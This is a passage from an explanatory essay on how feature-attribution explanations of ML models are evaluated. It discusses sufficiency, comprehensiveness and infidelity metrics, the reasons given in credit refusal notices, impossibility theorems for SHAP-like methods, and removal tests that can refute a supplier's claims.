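Under the second assumption, a single counterexample shows that a method is unfaithful, but proving it faithful could require checking every possible input. Jacovi and Goldberg also point out that an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information, which means the two will always diverge on some inputs. Nearly every method will therefore fail a strict yes-or-no standard, so they call for degrees of faithfulness instead. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering, or for one group of similar inputs but not for others.

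A graded standard is more realistic, but it needs a scale, and the existing scores don't supply one. A sufficiency of 0.10, for example, doesn't mean that the explanation is 90% faithful.

Measuring how useful an explanation is to users doesn't show whether it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its prediction is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking explanations more and make better decisions as a result, but the highlighted text would have nothing to do with how the model decided.

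### Choosing the claim to test

Shanklin and colleagues see the choice between sufficiency and comprehensiveness as a choice of what to claim with an explanation. A third metric, explanation infidelity, corresponds to a different claim, that an attribution predicts how much the output will change when features change. Infidelity is the mean squared error of these predictions, so lower is better.

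They apply it to the same four-feature model on which sufficiency and comprehensiveness disagree. Removing the features one at a time lowers the model's probability from 1 by 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. The table shows scores for three attributions, each rescaled to probabilities. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use the two top-ranked features.

| Attribution for features 1 to 4 | Top two | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
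|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | 2 and 3 | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15 | 3 and 4 | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

The first attribution predicts all four drops exactly, so its infidelity is 0. The second is off by 0.50, 0.05, 0.05 and 0. The squares of these errors sum to 0.255 and average 0.064, which is its infidelity. Infidelity therefore ranks the first attribution above the second. Sufficiency reverses that order, because the model's probability is only 0.05 with features 1 and 2 alone, but 0.35 with features 2 and 3. The first attribution scores worst of the three on both metrics other than infidelity.

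The first attribution best predicts what happens when one feature is removed, but it is poor at identifying which two features could support the answer without the rest. Shanklin and colleagues therefore consider it a mistake to look for one correct metric. Users of an explanation have to decide what it should show, based on its form, the rules that govern it and its purpose.

This is a good account of why the scores disagree, but it assumes a behavioural standard. Shanklin and colleagues' framework covers only metrics that compare a fixed model's outputs on different inputs. They mention but don't pursue a rival view, on which an explanation is faithful only if the model's internal computation runs through it. Choosing the right one of these metrics therefore won't help anyone who wants to distinguish program A from program B.

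### Reasons for refusing credit

Shanklin and colleagues apply their approach to the notices that American creditors must send to applicants they refuse. The procedure proposed at Wells Fargo groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. It then uses Shapley values to divide the difference between the two scores among the factors. The notice names the factors with the largest shares.

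The purpose of a refusal notice favours a reference profile close to the pass mark. The notice explains why the creditor refused an application it might have approved, and one purpose of the law is to show applicants where they fell short. The official interpretation of the rules also lists, as one acceptable method, a comparison with applicants at or slightly above the passing score. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, although its published example uses a more favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each measure.

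The setting doesn't determine how to treat factors that act together. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and high use of available credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only in combination. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method gives history and credit use 2 points each, so a notice that lists two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the credit-use figure alone would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either of the named factors. If that figure was a reporting error, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

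Comprehensiveness and sufficiency also disagree about this applicant. The table applies them to three possible notices, using the points on the risk score.

| Reasons named | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments and inquiries | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| Late payments and credit use | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| Credit history and credit use | 4.0 | 5.5 |

The Shapley notice scores higher on sufficiency, because late payments and inquiries account for 5.5 of the 9.5 points on their own. Late payments and credit use score higher on comprehensiveness, because correcting those two would remove 7 points.

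Shanklin and colleagues show that ranking factors by what correcting each one would achieve fails in the OR case, where a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad. When both are bad, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place. The ranking would therefore give neither factor any weight, and a notice meant to help applicants might omit the cause of the refusal.

They don't specify how joint effects should determine which reasons come first. The regulations don't either, since they prescribe no single method and don't require a creditor to explain how a factor counted against the applicant. More accurate measurement wouldn't resolve the question, because people could agree on every number in the example and still disagree about which two reasons the applicant should receive.

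### What attributions cannot establish

Some claims are beyond the reach of whole classes of attribution. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study questions about how a model's output changes when a feature moves away from its present value, such as whether a higher income would improve an applicant's chances. Their main theorem covers attribution methods with two properties:

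- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output on a baseline, such as the training data or an input of all zeros.
- **Linearity:** if the model just adds up separate effects of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get on its own.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for such methods, no rule for answering these questions from the attribution alone is guaranteed to do better than random guessing.

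Suppose two models decide whether to approve an applicant using only income, which is 1 on some scale for this applicant and 0 at the baseline. Model P's approval probability is 0.6 times income. Model Q's rises from 0 to 0.8 as income goes from 0 to 0.8, then falls, passing through 0.6 at an income of 1. Both models output 0.6 at an income of 1 and 0 at the baseline, so completeness requires an attribution of 0.6 in both cases. A small rise in income would increase the applicant's approval probability under P and reduce it under Q, even though the attribution is the same.

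The theorem makes two assumptions. The first is that the feature can take a range of values around its current one and the baseline includes values outside that range, so the theorem doesn't directly cover a word that is simply present or absent. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour of interest with a different pattern elsewhere, as neural networks of moderate size can.

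The guarantee concerns the worst case over all such models, so the methods might work better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested networks on five tabular datasets and three image collections, using each method to infer whether raising a feature would increase the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images no method was much better than guessing.

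Despite the theorem, most attribution methods correctly describe a linear model, and the gradient reliably shows whether an output is sensitive to sufficiently small changes. Researchers can also always change a feature and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues give an example of testing whether small changes to ten pixels of a watermark affect the output, when there is a known limit on how quickly the output can change. About 20,000 runs would detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. For a single pixel, their formula gives a 92% chance of detection with five runs.

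Removal tests are direct queries too, so the theorem is not evidence against them. Setting income to zero lowers the output by 0.6 under both P and Q, so income has the same comprehensiveness in the two models. The score correctly shows that both models depend on income, but the applicant can't learn from it whether earning more would help.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves another limit, with a proof verified by the checker Lean. When features are collinear (they rise and fall together), no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose "portable" and "emergency" nearly always occur together in a hospital's reports. One trained model may rely on the first word and an equally accurate one on the second. A faithful ranking then has to change from one model to the other, unless it leaves the two words unranked and is therefore incomplete. This matters for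 general statements about which features are important in a kind of data, but an auditor who examines one fixed model doesn't need stability.

### What a sufficiency score responds to

A good sufficiency score seems to show that a rationale is informative. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) tested this in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* by checking whether the rationales with the best scores are also the most useful for training. They used four small language models and human-marked rationales from six datasets. For each task, they trained one version of the model normally and another with an extra objective that pushed its attention towards the marked words.

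Sufficiency didn't predict where the extra training would help. For BERT, datasets with better sufficiency scores tended to show larger gains, but the correlation (−0.49, p = 0.33) was weak evidence because it rested on only six data points. The other three models showed little or no relationship. Sufficiency was also unrelated to how well a model could learn to pick out the marked words.

For individual texts, the pattern was often reversed. Kamp and colleagues compared the tenth of texts with the worst (highest) sufficiency scores with the tenth that had the best (lowest). On the task where BERT gained most from the extra training, the trained model was right 62 percentage points more often on the texts with the worst scores. The gap was 75 points for GPT-Neo, but only 9 for Pythia and 1 for ModernBERT.

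They conclude that sufficiency reflects the effect of the context (the words outside the rationale) and propose renaming it "contextual impact". A high score shows that the context changed the prediction, but a low score shows little about how informative the rationale itself is.

However, part of the pattern follows from how the score is calculated. Kamp and colleagues measured the probability of the correct label, not of the label the model predicted. A score of 0.8 requires the model to have given the correct label a probability of at least 0.8 on the full text, so its prediction must have been right. With two classes, a score of −0.8 means the prediction was wrong. The model will therefore tend to be right on texts with very high scores, whatever the quality of their rationales.

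The new name is still a fair description of the formula. But the score gives only the net effect of the context, so large effects can cancel out. If one phrase outside the rationale raises the probability of "positive" by 0.2 and another lowers it by 0.2, sufficiency is 0, the same score as if the model had ignored both.

The score also depends on how much text the rationale includes. In a hate-speech dataset with several annotators, sufficiency was better for all four models when the rationale included every word that any annotator had marked than when it included only the words that all of them had marked. This is to be expected, since longer rationales leave out less of the text.

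Kamp and colleagues' results are evidence against using sufficiency to decide which rationales a developer should collect or train on. They don't show that sufficiency is useless for checking explanations, because the rationales in the study came from people, and a rationale can describe a model's behaviour correctly without being good training material.

### Claims that removal can refute

The best argument for these scores rests on a modest claim about what they show. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a heatmap as a set of claims about which parts of the input matter more, and removing parts of the input as a stress test of those claims. Some of the claims imply definite predictions about the explained model's outputs, and a wrong prediction refutes the claim even if nobody understands how the network works.

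| Claim about the explained model | Result that refutes it |
|---|---|
| Its output never depends on this feature | Changing only this feature changes the output for some input |
| This prediction needs these words | The prediction stays the same when they are removed |
| These words are enough for this prediction | The prediction changes when only they are kept |
| Removing this word has more effect than removing that one | The measured effects are in the opposite order |

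Suppose the supplier of a hospital's diagnostic model explains a pneumonia diagnosis by pointing to the word "consolidation" in the report and says that the scanner tag made no difference. The hospital deletes the tag, and the probability of pneumonia falls from 0.90 to 0.30. The claim about the tag is false for this report, at least when the hospital tests it by deletion. The supplier may object that deleting the tag produced an unusual report, and the hospital can answer by replacing the tag with the name of another scanner. If the supplier had claimed that the output never depends on the tag, the objection would fail, because one change in the output refutes that claim even if the report is unusual.

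Passing a test is much weaker evidence. If removing a word has no effect, another word may have taken its place, as in the OR model. Explanations that ignore the model can usually score better than random ones, and a company that knows the test in advance can build a model to pass it, as Hsia and colleagues did with their case detector. No removal test can confirm or refute the claim that program A based its decision on "superb", because program B would produce the same results.

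A refutation also applies only to the model that produced the outputs, so a test with an outside classifier would not have refuted the supplier's claim. An auditor with access to the explained model needs only two or three runs for each check in the table, and so could test the reasons given to every refused applicant.
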